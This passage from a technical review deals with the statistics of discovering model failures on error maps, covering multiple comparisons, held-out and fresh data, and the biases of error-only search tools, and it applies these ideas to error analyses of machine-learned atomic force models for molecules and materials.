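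Giving the describing model the tested model's step-by-step reasoning as well sometimes made the match worse, because the descriptions focused on how complex the problems were or how many steps they took instead of on the mathematical concept involved. This vagueness is hard to notice by reading a description, since "multi-step problems" is true of most of the errors. Applying the description to all the questions, including those the tested model answered correctly, would reveal the vagueness.

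An ordinary map also doesn't show how specific a prompt is, because general and detailed prompts both appear as dots. *PROMPT2BOX* (2026) draws each prompt as a box, with smaller boxes for more specific prompts, and uses colour to separate the areas where a language model does better from those where it does worse. In a trial with 150 prompts from each of three collections, prompts from the collection chosen to be harder and more specific consistently had smaller boxes, while a map of points did not clearly separate the collections. Such a display could help an analyst see whether a model fails on a whole topic or only on detailed requests within it.

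People can apply even a good description too broadly. Stringham and colleagues asked 20 people to judge whether they should rely on GPT-3.5 for particular questions, before and after seeing descriptions of where it was strong and weak. Eighteen of them judged more accurately afterward. However, accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios, and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. The participants seem to have matched these questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. The rule "night and rain" is hard to misapply in this way, because the time and the weather record determine which pictures it covers.

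## Testing whether the failure is real

The analyst in the crossing example found the rule "night and rain", with its 22% error rate, by looking for places with many errors. Such a search also finds groups whose error rates are high only by chance. Chance cannot explain this rule's 110 errors in 500 records, because an average group of that size would have 25. In a smaller group, chance alone can produce an error rate this high.

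### How a search inflates the error rate

Suppose a model errs at random on 5% of its inputs, so that no kind of input is harder than any other. Someone divides 10,000 held-out examples into 200 groups of 50. A group has 2.5 errors on average, and the chance that one particular group has eight or more is

$$P(X\ge 8)=\sum_{k=8}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.05^{k}\,0.95^{50-k}\approx 0.0032 .$$

Eight errors in 50 is a rate of 16%, more than three times the average. If the analyst had picked the group before looking at any errors, this would be good evidence of a weakness, since it happens by chance only about 0.3% of the time. But if the analyst picks the worst group after looking at all 200, the relevant probability is that at least one of them has eight or more errors:

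$$1-(1-0.0032)^{200}\approx 0.47 .$$

| Groups examined | Chance that at least one has 8 or more errors in 50 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 200 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 96% |

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of error on every example, and an analyst divides the examples into 200 groups of 50. In nine cases out of ten, the worst group has at least seven errors, a rate of at least 14%. That group would look like a clear weakness, even though the model is no worse there than elsewhere. On 50 fresh examples of the same kind, the expected number of errors would be 2.5.

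An analyst with a brush chooses from far more than 200 groups. Even if a rectangle's corners had to lie on a grid of 20 by 20 cells, there would be 44,100 possible rectangles. Many of them overlap, so they do not amount to 44,100 separate chances. But a freehand loop adds freedom because it can bend around the errors, as the analyst's loop at the crossings probably did.

The search also makes real weaknesses look worse than they are. If a model's true error rate on a group of 50 examples is 10%, and an analyst investigates only groups with eight or more errors, the group will reach that threshold about 12% of the time. When it does, its observed error rate is at least 16% and averages 17.6%.

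### Errors without the successes around them

A tool that returns only misclassified images introduces another bias, one that isn't due to chance. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy on photographs of zebras with people. If the tool returns only the 10% that the model misclassified, a user could easily conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

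Collecting more data does not help. The tool returns only the errors, 100 from 1,000 such photographs and 1,000 from 10,000, so the apparent accuracy is zero both times. The user has to find the other photographs that fit the description, including those the model got right. Johnson and colleagues suspect that existing tools are prone to leaving these out because they were designed to return groups with high error rates. An analyst can make the same mistake by filtering a map to show only the errors and then describing a cluster that remains.

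### How often exploration misleads people

In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) measured how many false conclusions people draw from interactive plots. Hullman and Gelman (2021) describe the design in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*. Twenty-eight moderately experienced analysts used an interactive tool to explore samples from a synthetic population whose real patterns were known. They reported any observation they considered reliable, such as a difference between two groups or the shape of a distribution. Zgraggen and colleagues also questioned the analysts and recorded their eye movements to track comparisons they made but didn't report. More than 60% of the conclusions were false when checked against the population.

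*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (Zhao, De Stefani and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that helps explain how the share of false findings can get so high. An analyst tests 100 possible relationships, of which 10 are real. Each test detects a real relationship 80% of the time and wrongly reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time. The analyst can expect 8 true findings and 4.5 false ones, so more than a third of the findings are false even though every test was done properly. If 50 of the 100 relationships were real, the analyst could expect 40 true findings and 2.5 false ones, so only about 6% would be false.

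The 60% figure therefore depends on how many real patterns the synthetic data contained, so it does not carry over directly to maps of model errors. A larger share of an analyst's findings will be false when the model is good than when it has many severe weaknesses.

People seldom correct for this on their own. When Zhao and colleagues asked people to explore census data, all of them reported several findings within minutes, but almost none checked whether a difference was larger than chance would produce. The type of plot also matters. Hullman and Gelman describe experiments by Nguyen and colleagues in which novice analysts saw either plain averages or the individual records behind them. Those who saw the records were less confident and more sensitive to whether there were 50 records or 1,000. Like a chart of averages, a chart of error rates by region hides the number of records, because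 16% of 50 and 16% of 5,000 produce bars of equal height.

### Correcting for the number of comparisons

The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With 200 groups and a limit of 5%, each group is tested at 0.025%. If the model's average error rate is also 5%, a group of 50 then needs ten errors to count as a finding, whereas six would be enough if it were the only group.

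The correction prevents most false alarms, but it also makes real weaknesses much harder to detect. If the model's true error rate on a group is 15%, the group reaches six errors 78% of the time but ten errors only 21% of the time, so the corrected test misses most real failures of that size.

A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The standard procedure needs the results of all the tests before it can decide which ones count, but an analyst brushing a map does not know how many regions are still to come. Zhao and colleagues therefore built on alpha-investing, in which the analyst starts with a budget of error probability, each test spends some of it, and each discovery earns some back. In the original method, the analyst has to judge how valuable each test will be. Because people learn which questions matter only as they explore,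 Zhao and colleagues designed rules that automatically set how much to spend on each test.

The software also needs a rule for what counts as a test. Zhao and colleagues' system, AWARE, counts any plot with a filter but not a plot of the whole dataset. By default, it tests whether the filter changes the distribution. The user can overrule this, for instance by declaring that a plot only describes the data. On an error map, every brushed selection would count by default, including those in which the analyst saw nothing interesting. After four such selections, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level is 18.5%.

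Automatic searches need the same treatment. De Stefani, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *VizRec*, examine software that checks thousands of charts in seconds and recommends the interesting ones. They ran a recommendation method on 2,644 responses to a survey of 35 mostly unrelated questions, such as whether people would rather drive an electric car and whether they played Pokémon Go. It recommended charts that seemed to link certain beliefs to voting, but some of those charts failed a test that allowed for the size of the search. A tool that ranks more than a million rules by error rate has the same problem on a larger scale.

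Counting the tests that someone ran may still not be enough, because the data can influence which test they choose. Pu and Kay (2018) describe this problem in *The garden of forking paths in visualization*, whose title uses a term from Gelman and Loken. For example, an analyst may test only rainy nights, but would have tested foggy mornings if the map had looked different. The usual error probabilities then do not hold, even though the analyst ran only one test.

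### The objection that a plot is not a test

Hullman and Gelman object to treating each plot as one test. A person can check a single scatterplot for clumps, an upward trend, a longer tail on one side and much else. People often do not know what they expected until they see something that violates it, so any count of the tests is arbitrary.

They also object to the usual null hypothesis, that there is no difference at all, because it is implausible in most real settings. Hardly any kind of crossing picture will have an error rate of exactly 5%, so the city learns little by rejecting that hypothesis. It would rather know how large the difference is.

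They propose instead to treat every exploratory plot as a model check. The analyst has at least a vague model of how the data arose, and compares the real data $y$ with data $y^{\text{rep}}$ that the model would generate. Software can make this explicit by simulating several datasets of the same size and drawing the same plot for each. At the crossings, for example, the analyst might suppose that darkness and rain each add a fixed amount to the error rate. Dry nights had a rate of 4%, and rain added 0.4 points during the day, so the model predicts about 4.4% for rainy nights, or 22 errors in 500 records. The real number was 110, so the model is badly wrong about rainy nights. *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024), a post on Gelman's blog, goes further and treats all data analysis as exploratory.

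VanderPlas (2021) replied in *Designing Graphics Requires Useful Experimental Testing Frameworks* that the model-check theory, as Hullman and Gelman present it, is difficult to test or falsify. Zhao and colleagues had already granted that a plot can be purely descriptive, but argued that people usually draw some conclusion from what they see and use it to decide what to do next.

The worst of the 200 groups will look bad whether the analyst treats the map as a set of hypotheses or as a check of a model. Hullman and Gelman themselves worry that easier modelling could lead people to overfit, meaning to build explanations around the noise in one dataset, and they suggest that tools set some data aside for testing. Both sides therefore accept that a pattern needs checking on data that did not suggest it. They disagree mainly about what the software should do before that check.

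### Simulated plots and stated expectations

In a lineup, software hides the real plot among plots of data simulated from a null model, and an observer tries to pick it out. With one real plot and 19 simulated ones, a random guess is right 5% of the time. For an error map, the software could keep every dot in place and shuffle the colours, so that the same number of errors falls on random examples. If an observer cannot tell the real map from the shuffled ones, the real map's red patches are no more striking than those chance would produce.

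Shuffling takes little computation, but it assumes the model is equally likely to be wrong on every input. Most classifiers make more errors where two classes meet, so the real map would often stand out from the shuffled ones for a reason the analyst already knows. Koonchanok, Tawde and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Belief Elicitation Reduces the Incidence of False Discovery*, warn that an unrealistic null model can make the answer obvious and give the analyst false confidence. A stricter test would shuffle the errors only among examples on which the model had similar confidence. Any patch that still stood out would contain more errors than the model's confidence accounts for.

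The observer must also not have seen the real map, so the analyst who has been studying it cannot be the observer. Lineups are not widely used either. According to *eda and modeling* (2023), another post on Gelman's blog, they mostly exist as separate software packages rather than as features of the tools people use to explore data.

*EVM* (Kale, Guo and colleagues, 2023) builds model checks into an exploration tool. The user makes a chart, types a simple statistical model, and sees an animation of the model's predictions next to the real data. In one example, an analyst suspects that study time helps to explain how often students miss school. Predictions from models with and without study time look very similar, so the analyst becomes less convinced. Kale and colleagues tried the tool with 12 data scientists, whose use of the checks varied with their experience of modelling. They left out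 numerical results such as p-values so that users could not search for a significant one. They acknowledge that the models may give false assurance, and they consider held-back data a natural addition.

Another approach is to ask people what they expect before they see the data. Koonchanok and colleagues showed participants scatterplots sampled from known relationships, some of which were misleading about those relationships. Before seeing the points, some participants drew the trend they expected and set how certain they were. These participants drew 21% more correct conclusions and made 12% fewer false discoveries than those who gave their view only afterwards. In a second experiment, adding displays that highlighted conflicting evidence and the uncertainty of the sample brought no significant further improvement.

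Expectations were a useful guide because the questions concerned everyday matters, such as whether programmers with higher incomes have less free time, and Koonchanok and colleagues had anchored them to the beliefs of 40 other people. But an analyst may have no sensible expectation about which pictures confuse a neural network, and the most valuable findings are often ones nobody expected. Writing down a guess still takes almost no effort, and it prevents the analyst from deciding afterwards that the result was obvious.

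In an experiment reported in *Odds and insights* (Sarma, Pu and colleagues, 2024), some displays of uncertainty improved people's decisions and led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction for multiple comparisons.

### Holding data back

The analyst can avoid counting comparisons by splitting the data before exploring. One half goes on the map, and nobody looks at the errors in the other half until the analyst has written a description to test. The analyst can brush the first half as often as they like without affecting the second. Zgraggen and colleagues found that correcting for every comparison, reported or not, could achieve similar results to using a separate validation dataset. But their correction, unlike a split, required a record of everything the analysts had looked at.

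De Stefani and colleagues list the drawbacks of splitting the data into two halves. An observation from the first half isn't a finding until the second half confirms it, which is awkward because each observation usually leads to the next. An analyst who follows a false lead early on may spend hours refining it.

A split also reduces the chance of detecting a real failure. Suppose a region contains 1% of the city's 10,000 records and the model's true error rate there is 15%. Half the data contains about 50 of these records, and a single test at the 5% level would confirm the weakness 78% of the time. With all 100 records, the test would confirm it 94% of the time, provided the analyst had named the region in advance. The region is also harder to notice after a split, because the map shows only half of its points.

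The held-back half also becomes less reliable as the analyst tests more descriptions on it. If the analyst tests 20 descriptions at the 5% level and none is true, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The Bonferroni correction applies again, but it is much milder for 20 written descriptions than for thousands of brushed regions.

### Fresh examples that match the description

If a model is in use, the analyst can often collect new data instead of setting aside half of the existing data. The analyst writes the description down, gathers new examples that fit it, labels them, and computes the error rate. The analyst counts every new example that fits, whether the model was right or wrong, so the result is free of both the zebra bias and the bias from the search.

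The difficult part is finding the examples. Johnson and colleagues checked 180 descriptions that people had written of groups of photographs. For each description, they ranked candidate photographs by CLIP similarity, inspected up to 80 of the closest, and kept up to 40 that matched. They found at least 15 matching photographs for only 136 of the descriptions. Their candidates came from the same test set that the tools had searched for errors, so the procedure deals with the zebra bias better than with chance, whereas new photographs would deal with both.

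The search method can also change the result. The model found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP rated most similar to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the photographs CLIP rates as very similar usually show the broccoli clearly. For skis the difference went the other way, with 62% for the closest photographs and 74% for all of them. If the model succeeded on 65% of the photographs that CLIP retrieved for some description involving broccoli, this would look like a strength compared with 58% but a serious failure compared with 88%. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared each retrieved group with a retrieved sample of the whole class.

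When they changed the ranking to favour photographs that fitted the full description better than they fitted the class name alone, the model's accuracy on matching photographs for five descriptions fell from 47% to 30%. Their overall conclusions held under every method they tried, but the size of an individual gap depends on how the examples were found.

The crossing rule is easier to test, because the city records the time and the weather for every picture. About one record in 20 comes from a rainy night, so the analyst needs some 2,000 new records to obtain 100 matching ones, but only those 100 need labels. Suppose that the model is wrong on 20 of them. An approximate 95% interval for the true error rate is

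$$0.20\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20\times0.80}{100}}=0.20\pm0.078 ,$$

or roughly 12% to 28%. This excludes the overall rate of 5%. If the true rate on rainy nights were 5%, a sample of 100 would contain 20 or more errors about once in ten million times. The number of regions the analyst brushed earlier is irrelevant, since none of that brushing affected the new records. With only ten fresh records and two errors, the observed rate would also be 20%, but a model with a 5% error rate produces at least two errors in ten about 9% of the time.

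The interval shows that there is a gap, but it could be as small as 7 percentage points or as large as 23. If the city counts a region as a failure only when the gap exceeds 10 points, the lower end of the interval would have to be above 15%. With an observed rate of 20%, that would take about 250 fresh records.

The analyst should also sample records that the rule doesn't flag. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for examples that contradict a user's hypothesis, since most retrieve examples similar to those that prompted it. Suppose the analyst also labels 100 new records from dry nights and finds 4 errors. The error rate is 16 percentage points lower than on rainy nights, with an interval of roughly 7 to 25, which supports including rain in the rule. Without this comparison, a high error rate on rainy nights could equally mean that the model had become worse on all nights.

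The interval formula assumes that the records are independent. If all 100 came from one storm, or most came from one camera with a dirty lens, they would be closer to a single observation than to 100. The analyst should therefore draw them from several nights and many cameras, and check whether a few cameras account for most of the errors. A smaller group inside the region may account for the whole failure, a risk also noted in the paper with the zebra example. The error rate for the whole region would not reveal this.

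## A scientific case: errors of atomic force models across many molecules and materials

Chemists and materials scientists often study a substance by simulating its atoms. The program computes the force on every atom, moves the atoms a tiny step, and repeats this many thousands of times. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum method, gives accurate forces, but it takes so much computing time that the simulations have to stay small and short. Atomic force models are learned models that replace it. They take the elements and positions of a set of atoms, an arrangement known as a configuration, and predict its energy $E$ and the force on each atom $i$:

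$$F_i=-\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the atom's position, so the force points in the direction in which the energy falls fastest. The correct answers come from DFT, so a researcher can get a label for any configuration by running the calculation. The newest models cover most of the periodic table, and developers judge them on many substances at once. *Origins of Universal Machine Learning Force-Field Errors in Multicomponent Materials* (Du, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 7,599 configurations of metals, oxygen compounds and other compounds.

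### Why one average force error misleads

Force predictions are scored by the size of their error, usually the average difference between the predicted force and the DFT force over all atoms, in electronvolts per ångström (eV/Å, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). *FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "dilution effect", in which this average can hide errors on a small but important group of atoms. Most atoms in common datasets are near their resting positions, where the forces are small. Atoms with a force above 1 eV/Å make up only 6.1% of one widely used training set, but they are the ones that matter when ions move through a battery material or a crystal gets hot.

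The average can also mislead in the other direction. Amirian and colleagues tested eleven models on a dataset with more of these strongly pushed atoms. Two of them compare as follows, with errors in the size of the predicted force.

| | M3GNet | UMA |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all atoms (eV/Å) | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Atoms with an error below 0.01 eV/Å | 4.6% | 15.1% |
| Atoms with an error above 1 eV/Å | 10.8% | 2.7% |
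| Average error on the other atoms (eV/Å) | 0.26 | 0.12 |

UMA has the highest average error of the eleven models, yet it is more accurate than M3GNet on most atoms. Its error exceeds 1 eV/Å on 2.7% of atoms, and judging from the figures, those errors average about 16 eV/Å and make up roughly four fifths of its average error. These huge errors did not occur on a second dataset, drawn from a collection that UMA had trained on.

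Which model is better depends on the task. Software that searches for a stable structure often stops when the forces fall below 0.001 to 0.01 eV/Å, so it needs many very accurate predictions. In a long simulation, a single huge error can push the atoms into a physically impossible arrangement, which makes everything computed afterwards worthless.

Similarly, Du and colleagues found that the model with the lowest average force error, PET-OAM-XL, ranked fourth on its combined errors for elasticity, vibrations and surface reactions. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the top models on one leaderboard now score almost the same, so small gains there may reflect inconsistencies in the reference data.

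### FFAST: from an error curve to part of a molecule

Fonseca, Poltavsky and Tkatchenko (2023), in *Force Field Analysis Software and Tools (FFAST)*, present a program for finding where an atomic force model fails. It plots the distribution of errors, the errors over the course of a simulation, and the average error in each cluster of similar configurations. It also supports brushing with linked views, since the user can zoom into part of a plot, save the configurations there as a subset, and open them in a three-dimensional viewer that shows the molecule with each atom coloured by its error.

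The first case is stachyose, a sugar of 87 atoms whose four rings form a chain. NequIP, a model trained on 1,000 configurations from a simulation of the molecule, had an average force error of 0.58 kcal/(mol Å), or about 0.025 eV/Å. Most of its energy errors were below 1 kcal/mol, the usual standard for chemical accuracy. But the distribution of force errors had two peaks, which suggested that the model was more accurate on some parts of the molecule than on others.

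Splitting the errors by element explained most of this. The average error was 0.40 on the 42 hydrogen atoms, 0.83 on the 24 carbons and 0.66 on the 21 oxygens, and together these give the overall figure:

$$\frac{42\times0.40+24\times0.83+21\times0.66}{87}\approx0.58 .$$

Nearly half the atoms are hydrogens, the easiest element for the model, so the average mostly reflects how well it handles them. The curves for carbon and oxygen each still had a second hump, so Fonseca and colleagues coloured every atom in the viewer by its average error. The worst carbons and oxygens were at the glycosidic bonds, which join one ring to the next. The researchers then computed the errors by position in the molecule.

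| Position | Carbon error, kcal/(mol Å) | Oxygen error, kcal/(mol Å) |
|---|---|---|
| At a link between rings | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Elsewhere in a ring | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| In a side chain | 0.77 | 0.57 |

The model's error is 56% higher for an oxygen at a link than for one in a side chain. Fonseca and colleagues argue that a simulation is only as good as the model's predictions for the atoms it predicts worst, and recommend treating the model's practical error as about 0.9 instead of 0.58. A second model, MACE, showed the same pattern when trained on the same configurations.

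The second case examines which configurations, as well as which atoms, are hard for the models. Docosahexaenoic acid (DHA) is a fatty acid of 56 atoms with a long, flexible tail. It folds up and stretches out about six times during the simulation, which FFAST shows by plotting the molecule's overall width against time. The average force error was 0.20 kcal/(mol Å) for MACE and 0.33 for NequIP, and both models' errors rose and fell at the same moments. When Fonseca and colleagues opened the error peaks in the viewer, they saw folded molecules, while the valleys contained extended ones. Grouping the configurations into 50 clusters gave the same result, although the worst cluster's error was less than twice the best cluster's.

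Colouring the atoms showed that the carbons at the head of the molecule, next to its two oxygen atoms, had clearly higher errors than the rest of the chain. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that these carbons have a greater variety of neighbours, especially when the tail folds back towards them, so the model has more to learn from the same number of examples. They propose assigning atoms of the same element different types depending on their surroundings.

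The errors in the folded states and at the ring links were measured, but the explanation for them is still a hypothesis. Both models fail in the same places, so a quirk of one design is a less likely cause, but they learned from the same 1,000 configurations and could both be affected by a gap in that data. Fonseca and colleagues partly checked for such a gap in DHA. The widths, energies and forces in the training set had the same distributions as in the full simulation, so folded states were not missing from it. They did not try the new atom types or test the models on another sugar with the same links, either of which could have shown the explanation to be wrong.

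### The same errors on two maps

FFAST users look at errors in a single molecule, so atom 17 is the same atom in every configuration. A map of configurations with different numbers of atoms needs a representation that makes them comparable. One common choice is to list, for every atom, a few numbers that summarise the distances and angles to its neighbours. Smaller configurations produce shorter lists, so researchers pad them with zeros.

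Suppose one number describes each atom, and a crystal's repeating cell contains two atoms with the value 0.8. Padded with zeros to four places, the cell's list is (0.8, 0.8, 0, 0). Two copies of the cell side by side describe the same crystal, but their list is (0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8), which is 1.13 away from the first list. The list for a different crystal, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), is 0.42 away from that first list.

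Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Efficient Machine Learning Potentials via Difference Vectors Based on Local Atomic Environments*, replace the padded list with one that does not depend on the number of atoms. They make a histogram of each descriptive number over all the atoms and compare it with the histogram for a fixed reference structure. The difference vector has a 1 for each interval where the two histograms differ and a 0 where they match. On a PCA map, a crystal cell and larger blocks of the same crystal landed in different places with padding but on the same spot with difference vectors. On a t-SNE map of 4,000 configurations of hydrogen gas and 25,439 of solid hydrogen, padding split the gas into two clusters that contained physically similar configurations, while difference vectors kept it in one.

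They then marked the 20 configurations with the highest prediction errors on two t-SNE maps, one for each representation. On the map made from difference vectors, most of the 20 lay in two areas at the edge, apart from the training data. On the map made from padded lists, several lay among many other points that showed no sign of a problem. The model and its errors were the same on both maps, and only the coordinates differed.

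An analyst with only the second map could easily have mistaken those configurations for ordinary ones and trusted the model on them. An ordinary position on a map means only that the chosen representation did not separate the input from others, which is the same problem as with merged groups. t-SNE makes this problem worse by drawing even remote inputs close to others.

The opposite reading, that an isolated point is likely to have a high error, has weaker support here. Shao and colleagues judged the maps by eye, used 20 points, and did not report how many isolated points had low errors. Du and colleagues worked on a much larger scale and used a standard representation instead of a map. For each configuration, they computed how far its atoms' surroundings were from the nearest surroundings in the training data. The quarter of configurations furthest from the training data had median force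 errors 1.59 to 2.49 times those of the nearest quarter, depending on the model. But the rank correlation between distance and force error was only 0.34 to 0.50, and for energy error it was close to zero.

The configurations that models get most wrong can look more like the training data than those they get most right, if similarity is judged by a single descriptive number. Du and colleagues measured how unevenly each atom's neighbours are spaced in the benchmark and compared the results with OMat24, a large dataset that most of the models had trained on. They sorted the benchmark into five groups by force error. The group with the lowest errors had an overlap of 0.57 with the OMat24 distribution, where 1 would mean identical distributions, and the group with the highest errors had an overlap of 0.84.

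### Choosing structures to retrain on

After finding where a model fails, analysts usually add more configurations of that kind to its training data. *NepTrain and NepTrainKit* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs for this, built for a fast type of force model called NEP. NepTrainKit shows four linked plots, including a PCA map of the structures and plots of predicted against DFT energies and forces. Structures selected in one plot turn red in all four, and a viewer shows their atoms. The user can select points by hand, select the structures with the largest errors, or have the software flag structures in which two atoms are implausibly close.

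Another option, farthest-point sampling, takes no account of errors. It starts with one structure and repeatedly adds the structure $p$ whose nearest already chosen neighbour is furthest away:

$$p=\arg\max_{p\notin S}\ \min_{q\in S}\ \|p-q\| ,$$

where $S$ is the set chosen so far. This gives a varied training set from few expensive DFT calculations, but it relies on the representation in the same way as a map does. If a hard structure lies among easy ones, the method has no reason to choose it.

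Selecting by error avoids that problem but requires care in deciding which structures to remove. Chen and colleagues offer the selection mainly as a way to find and remove anomalies. Removing a failed DFT calculation improves the data, but removing a real arrangement that the model handles badly lowers the measured error without improving the model.

In their example, the companion program NepTrain generated thousands of slightly distorted crystals of caesium lead iodide, a solar cell material, and picked 200. It then trained a model, ran simulations, added new structures from those simulations and retrained. The final model's force error was below 46 meV/Å, close to the 43.7 meV/Å of an earlier model by another group that used 510 structures. It predicted the crystal's two phase changes at 309 and 404 K, while a separate study by Fransson and colleagues had reported 297 and 438 K. Since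 the program chose the structures automatically, the example does not show whether selecting them by hand in linked plots leads to a better model.

NepTrainKit places each structure on its map by averaging the descriptions of its atoms. *Cluster-based Structural Similarity for Dataset Visualization and Data Selection* (Iwasaki and Caro, 2026) shows that averaging can hide differences in composition. It maps 7,210 small organic molecules twice, first using averages and then using five representative atoms per molecule. Molecules of different composition mixed in a single cloud on the first map but formed clearly separate groups on the second. A single sulphur atom barely changes an average over 20 atoms, but it can be one of the five representatives. Part of the separation follows from the paper's definition of similarity, which is zero between atoms of different elements. However, comparing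 all the atoms under the same definition separated the groups less well and took about 50 times as long.

### Drawing the energy along physical coordinates

Parackal, Armiento and Trybel (2026), in *Symmetry-restricted energy landscapes as a benchmark for machine learned interatomic potentials*, vary two coordinates of a crystal over a grid, compute the energy at every grid point with each model and with DFT, and compare the resulting contour maps. These plots use no projection.

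Symmetry reduces the number of coordinates to choose from. A crystal with $N$ atoms in its repeating cell has $6+3N$ adjustable numbers, six for the shape of the cell and three for the position of each atom, which makes 126 for a cell of 40 atoms. But in a symmetrical crystal many atoms are copies of one another, and moving one moves all its copies. In a compound of aluminium, titanium and nitrogen (AlTiN₃) with 40 atoms per cell, symmetry leaves only six free numbers for the positions of all the atoms. The user picks two of them, and the software marks the grid points where atoms would be unrealistically close together.

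The AlTiN₃ map revealed a false minimum in the energy predicted by MACE-MPA-0, one version of MACE. DFT and the other versions of MACE had no minimum there. To find a stable structure, software moves the atoms downhill in energy until it reaches a minimum. With MACE-MPA-0, the search became trapped at the false minimum and returned a structure that is not stable. The model agreed reasonably well with DFT near the true minimum, so a test set of configurations close to stable structures would probably not have revealed the problem.

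For a second crystal, of copper, oxygen and sulphur, another version of MACE led to a different energy minimum from all the other models, even when the atoms were free to break the crystal's symmetry. A tungsten nitride, W₂N₃, was not in any model's training data, yet all the models placed its minimum correctly. But CHGNet, SevenNet-0 and, to a lesser extent, ORB v2 predicted an implausible drop in energy where atoms nearly overlapped, and an early version of MACE had irregularities even at realistic distances.

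Each of the two axes is the position of a particular group of atoms within the cell. Each point on the map corresponds to exactly one configuration, so the map has none of the false neighbours found in projections, and its layout cannot create a gap or a valley.

The grid also includes configurations that are in no test set. Wickham and colleagues drew a model's predictions throughout the data space, but could measure errors only where they had labelled examples. Here DFT can compute the missing labels, whereas no calculation can give the correct label for an invented photograph.

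Each map varies only two coordinates, holds the others fixed, and leaves out movements that break the symmetry. Six free coordinates give 15 possible pairs, so mapping every pair on a 30 by 30 grid would take 13,500 DFT calculations, and the maps would still have these limits. Parackal and colleagues examined AlTiN₃ and the copper compound because the models had already disagreed about them. Checking for disagreement takes little computation and helps decide where to run DFT. However, examples chosen this way cannot show how common false minima are, and the check would miss a false minimum shared by every model.

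### Tracing errors across thousands of materials

FFAST can colour the atoms of stachyose because every configuration contains the same 87 atoms. Different materials don't share a fixed set of atoms, so an analyst comparing thousands of them needs properties that every atom has, whatever the substance. Some tools from 2026 make this exploration interactive. Chemiscope links a map of structures or single atoms to a three-dimensional viewer (Chorna et al., 2026, *Chemiscope 1.0*). The entry for ML-PEG in the British catalogue PSDI, *ML-PEG (Machine Learning Performance and Extrapolation Guide) Github Repository*, describes it as an early-release dashboard for comparing models on diverse systems and relating their errors to the underlying chemistry.

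Du and colleagues carried out the most detailed analysis of this kind, using fixed groups instead of a brush. Their benchmark consists of materials that mix at least five main elements. Such materials are rare in the training data. They grouped the configurations by chemical class and found that all the models tended to have higher force errors on the same classes, including compounds that combine oxygen with a halogen such as chlorine. They also grouped the configurations by how closely atoms were packed relative to their normal sizes. The median force error rose from about 60 meV/Å in the loosest tenth to about 240 meV/Å in the tightest.

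Du and colleagues tested whether oxygen-halogen compounds had higher errors only because their atoms were more tightly packed, by comparing compounds within three bands of similar tightness. In every band and for all eleven models, the oxygen-halogen compounds still had higher median errors than the compounds with halogens alone. For compounds that combine halogens with sulphur, selenium or tellurium, the excess error over those without halogens shrank within the bands, so tight packing explained part of it.

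They then tested whether any unusual distance between atoms increases the error, or only short ones. For each pair of elements, they compared contacts shorter than the median distance in the training data with contacts longer than it by the same amount. The average error was 234 to 249 meV/Å for the shorter contacts and 128 or 129 for the longer ones. This is likely because the energy rises much more steeply when atoms are squeezed together than when they are pulled apart, so the same small error in distance produces a larger error in force.

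Finally, they trained a separate model to predict the size of the force error from an atom's surroundings, and tested it on unseen groups of structures. A baseline that always predicted the same error was off by 72 meV/Å on average. A model given only how short the contacts were was off by 42 meV/Å, and adding the elements and the arrangement of the neighbours reduced this to 29 meV/Å. *MatOS* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for materials research, presents the same analysis as one of the system's cases and suggests using it to choose further DFT calculations.

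The error predictor learned from the average error of all eleven models, so it can point to atomic surroundings that are hard for most of them. It is much less likely to find a fault specific to one model, such as the false minimum in MACE-MPA-0.

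## Which failures low-dimensional views show and which they hide

Some failures are visible on almost any plot, but others are hidden even when the plot distorts nothing. Whether a failure shows up depends mainly on how many features it takes to describe the failing inputs and how many held-out examples fit that description.

### Failures that show well

Failures are easiest to see when the badly predicted points form a cluster away from the other data. *A critical examination of robustness and generalizability of machine learning prediction* (Li, DeCost and colleagues, 2022) describes such a cluster for a model that predicts the formation energy of materials, a measure of their stability. The model was trained on a 2018 database, and its average error on held-out materials from that database was 0.022 eV per atom. On 5,539 metal alloys added to the database by 2021, its average error was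 0.297 eV per atom. A UMAP plot of 90 features of the alloys put most of the badly predicted ones in a cluster away from the training data. A PCA plot of the same features showed no clear clusters.

UMAP can draw gaps that do not exist, so Li and colleagues checked the island against the original features. The training alloys covered only the lowest third of the range of one feature, which measures how unevenly an atom's neighbours are spaced. The badly predicted alloys had high values of this feature and few neighbours per atom. Counting training examples would not have revealed the problem, because the model did well on 538 new alloys with a crystal symmetry that only 15 training alloys shared.

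Adding 50 alloys from the island to the training data of a simpler model cut that model's average error on the new alloys to 0.13, compared with 0.27 after adding 50 new alloys chosen at random.

On a feature-space plot colored by error, errors at the edge of the data appear around the outside of the training examples. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests, each time leaving one kind of material out of training and then predicting it. They plotted the materials with UMAP and measured how densely training examples surrounded each test example. When they left out magnesium, 76% of the magnesium compounds still landed among the training materials, and the model did much worse on the other 24%. When they left out oxygen, 87% of the oxygen compounds landed outside, and there the model did little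 better than always guessing the average.

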